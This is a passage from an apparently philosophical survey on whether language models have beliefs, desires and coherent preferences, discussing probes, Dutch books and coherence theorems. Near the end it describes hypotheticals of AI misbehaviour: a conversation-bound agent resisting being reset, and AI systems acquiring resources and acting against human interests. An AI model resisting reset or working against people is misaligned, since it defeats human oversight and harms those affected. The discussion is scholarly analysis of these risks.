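Although Goldstein sets reward training aside, a reward-trained model can behave much like his organism. Suppose two options have rewards of .5 and .9, and the original model gave them equal probabilities. If β, the size of the penalty for changing the model, is .11, ideal training would give the better option a probability of about .974. Goldstein's organism would choose the better of two options with probability .95 + .05/2 = .975. If "maximises expected utility with some noise" is a good explanation of the organism's choices, it is a good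 explanation of the model's too.

The model's mistakes even depend on how much the rewards differ. If the rewards differed by only .04, the model would choose the better option 59 per cent of the time, while the organism would be just as reliable as before. If the original probabilities were unequal, the trained model would also favour answers common in human writing. That is a particular bias, and Goldstein allows that a system with such biases can have beliefs and desires.

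Real training is less tidy than this, so we have to look at how particular models behave. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number predicts most of a capable model's answers about a case, which is a good reason to attribute something like a credence to the model. The evidence for stable desires is weaker, partly because in many experiments the researchers tell the model what to value.

Goldstein suggests that a system might have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense if it behaves coherently as often as people do. Existing comparisons don't clearly show whether language models meet this standard. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people when it spent budgets, but some models would sell a mug for less than they would pay for it, a mistake people usually avoid.

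### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Other philosophers think that belief depends on a system's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues start from the fact that something can carry information without having beliefs. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. A state can also represent the world without being a belief. For example, someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but they would be mistaken if they believed it.

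Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so they doubt that purely pretrained models have beliefs. If they are right, a purely pretrained model that gives conflicting answers is arational, meaning that the standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

Developers could change this by connecting a model to a camera, training it on text chosen for its accuracy, or rewarding truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may be false. They also limit their measure of credence, which compares the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing, to models that don't lie. Millière and Buckner report a more basic objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that no available method reliably derives a credence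 in what some words mean from the probability of those words.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also look inside the model. Bets are a poor way to discover its beliefs, they argue, because a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter all of its internal states. A common tool is a probe, a separate program that learns to tell from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for whether a state that a probe finds is like a belief:

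- **Accuracy:** the state is usually right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** the state roughly obeys logic or the probability axioms, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way that a believer relies on a belief, to produce its output.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were right about common facts more than 80 per cent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is not sufficient evidence either, because a representation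 of "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same tests as a representation of "this is true".

To test whether the model uses the state, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the way a false belief would predict. For instance, if they reverse the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

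All four criteria are matters of degree, so incoherence counts against belief without ruling it out. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people don't have perfectly coherent beliefs either. They leave open whether any language model meets the criteria well enough.

Goldstein replies that such states would not be beliefs even if they were coherent. A belief must combine with desires to cause action, whereas a language model's output depends on which words are likely. Goldstein admits that this argument is not decisive, because a network could develop credences and utilities in its deeper layers and use them to set its token probabilities. But Goldstein argues that its outputs would still be incoherent, and imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only those probabilities. When the casino asked for prices, this person would have to accept a losing set of bets.

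The person could easily avoid the loss. If their credences were 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", they could give nearly all the probability to $21, $25 and $46 in the three conversations, and the casino could not guarantee itself a profit. The person would face a guaranteed loss only if something forced them to spread the probability over several prices. Goldstein's reply therefore depends on the earlier claim that training keeps a model's probabilities spread out, which is not true of every model.

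### Representations and actions

Goldstein is more sympathetic to the idea that language models have minds in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 paper with Levinstein. They conclude that the models represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using a probe, researchers could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the model's representation of one square, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using the representation, at least within the game.

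Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have stable enough dispositions to act. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such a system believes a test is failing and intends to fix it. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that its goals come from the user, it starts each session without memories, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences.

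The objection about where the goals come from seems the weakest of these objections. A builder gets the plans for a house from a client but still wants to finish the house. The patchwork is more troubling, because it may explain why a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

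Agency may require less than desire does. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin holds that to have desires, a system must also reason about what to do using a coherent set of goals it has learned. A coding system with conflicting preferences could therefore be an agent without having desires in this sense.

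Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from rationality to the stronger conclusion that language models do not think. *How LLMs might think*, a reply in *Mind & Language*, maintains that their argument fails and does not rule out that the models think only by association. Such thinking would be arational, so a model's failure to be rational would not show that it does not think.

However, there is evidence that these systems can do more than associate. An associative system continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" because those words often occur together. A rule of logic works the same way whatever the sentences are about. Millière and Buckner describe a network, of the type used in language models, that learned to trace chains of variables through computer programs whatever the variables' names or values. They also cite evidence that language models can form a general procedure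 for solving syllogisms, although facts a model has learned can override the procedure when they conflict with the premises.

### What counts as the agent

So far "the model" has meant two things. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, which would be the same in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which would exist in only one. The agent might also be the character that a model plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) distinguish such characters from the system that produces them. In their view, the underlying model has no authentic voice of its own, and with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". They add that if a character can send emails or use other tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look less important.

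A conversation and a character are different units. A user can ask for a dialogue between several characters in one conversation, and a company can have the same character serve thousands of customers.

What incoherence shows depends on whether the agent is the model or a single conversation. Suppose a model sells a ticket for $40 in one conversation and buys an identical one for $45 in another. If the model is a single agent, it has priced the same ticket inconsistently. If each conversation is a separate agent, two agents disagree about a price, and both may be rational. But if both conversations use the same company's account, the company loses $5 either way.

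The evidence favours different units in different cases. GPT-OSS-120B's nearly constant answers across sessions suggest a stable source, either in the model or in a character it regularly plays. But a model's willingness to gamble can depend on the role in its instructions, and its credences can depend on the reasoning it happens to write. It seems reasonable to attribute an attitude to whichever unit keeps it when irrelevant details change. A model might then have lasting beliefs about geography, while attitudes to risk belong only to a character it plays.

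Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because of it. Its answers would then conflict even if its beliefs and desires were consistent.

Goldstein thinks that which unit we treat as the agent also matters for safety. If the agent is the underlying model, it has little reason to resist the end of a conversation, because it can pursue the same goals in the next one. An agent that exists only within one conversation can't expect its successor to share its goals, so it may resist being reset.

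### Whether a sure loss shows irrationality

Even for a single agent, losing money is not always a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. A model that gets each offer in a new conversation lacks that knowledge. Its choices may still be circular, but then the circularity, rather than the lost money, would be the main reason to call them irrational.

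An agent's exposure to a sure loss is also a poor guide to how well it will do in practice. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of .5 now but expects to give it .6, on average, after tomorrow's weather report. A bookmaker can exploit the difference, but Reason and colleagues prove that, if the forecaster never bets more than it can pay, the largest guaranteed loss is a fraction D/(1 + D) of its wealth. D measures the distance between the two predictions and is .1 here, so the guaranteed loss is at most one eleventh of the forecaster's wealth.

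Reason and colleagues then looked at decisions about which data to collect. They compared two formulas that always agree for a coherent model, using eight types of model that only approximate correct updating. None was a large language model. Depending on the type, the formulas led to different choices of data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. More incoherent models tended to have more distorted rankings of the options. But when the formulas disagreed, the loss from following the worse one depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, and was unrelated to how incoherent the model was.

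For example, two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the loss from a disagreement was nearly nine times as large for one as for the other. Reason and colleagues treat incoherence as a warning sign but not as conclusive evidence.

Incoherence can do much more harm in one procedure than in another. In a simpler experiment, an incoherent model that used one of the formulas chose worse data than random selection. With the other formula, the same model did nearly as well as one that updated exactly. So we can't infer from a Dutch book against a language model how badly it will perform in a particular job.

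### Whether exploitation pushes systems towards expected utility

Some writers on AI have drawn a much stronger conclusion from sure losses, which is that advanced systems will come to maximise expected utility because otherwise others could exploit them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* states the central idea in its title. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* illustrates it with a money pump against an agent with circular preferences among fruits.

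Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that this reasoning fails. Harris, in a *Summary* of the paper, lists three claims that would together let us predict how AI systems will behave:

1. AI systems will avoid exploitation.
2. Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
3. We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

There are reasons to doubt each claim. A system only has to avoid the losses it is likely to meet, and it may be able to do that by refusing suspicious trades, even if its preferences stay incoherent. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, several newer models gave less coherent probabilities than GPT-OSS-120B, so progress in AI doesn't seem to bring coherence automatically. And even if we know that a system maximises expected utility, we can predict little about what it will do without knowing its utilities, because it might want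 to cure malaria or to collect stamps.

People often cite theorems to show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows this. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none, as when an agent loses money in a circle of trades. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, proves that an agent that breaks the axioms doesn't maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show whether that agent will lose anything.

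Thornley's main counterexamples are agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. It prefers the Paris job to the same job with £100 less pay, but it also has no preference between the Rome job and the worse-paid Paris job. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between the original two jobs would prefer the Rome job to the worse-paid Paris job. A trader could offer to swap the Paris job for the Rome job, and then the Rome job for the worse-paid Paris job. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up £100 worse off.

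The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the original job in Paris, it will refuse the worse-paid one. It avoids the loss without forming a preference between Paris and Rome.

One critic replied that a trader could always exploit such gaps by choosing the direction of the swaps. Combined with the familiar argument against circular preferences and the complete class theorem from statistics, this claim would amount to a coherence theorem. Thornley's policy answers the claim about gaps. Thornley also observes that the familiar argument rules out only circular preferences, but transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

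Other critics objected to Thornley's title, since the theorems people cite are genuine and do describe coherent agents. They thought Thornley needed a more convincing case against completeness. This is partly a dispute about the term "coherence theorem". Thornley seems right that avoiding sure losses does not by itself require an agent to maximise expected utility. However, the policy for avoiding them requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A language model that gets each offer in a new conversation can't follow this policy unless someone supplies a record of the options it rejected.

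Goldstein also rejects the prediction that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility. Bales and Thornley deny that the threat of exploitation would force a system to change, while Goldstein thinks that a next-word predictor could not change in this way even under pressure. Goldstein's claim is too strong, because developers can train a model to be more coherent, as Dragonevskiy did, or build it into a program that calculates expected utilities.

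Goldstein also suggests that the weakness could be useful. If AI systems acquired resources and began to act against human interests, people might be able to take some of those resources back through trades that the systems would keep accepting. Goldstein cautions that a model may choose consistently and avoid the loss if it can see its earlier answers, so the method might work only across separate or short conversations.
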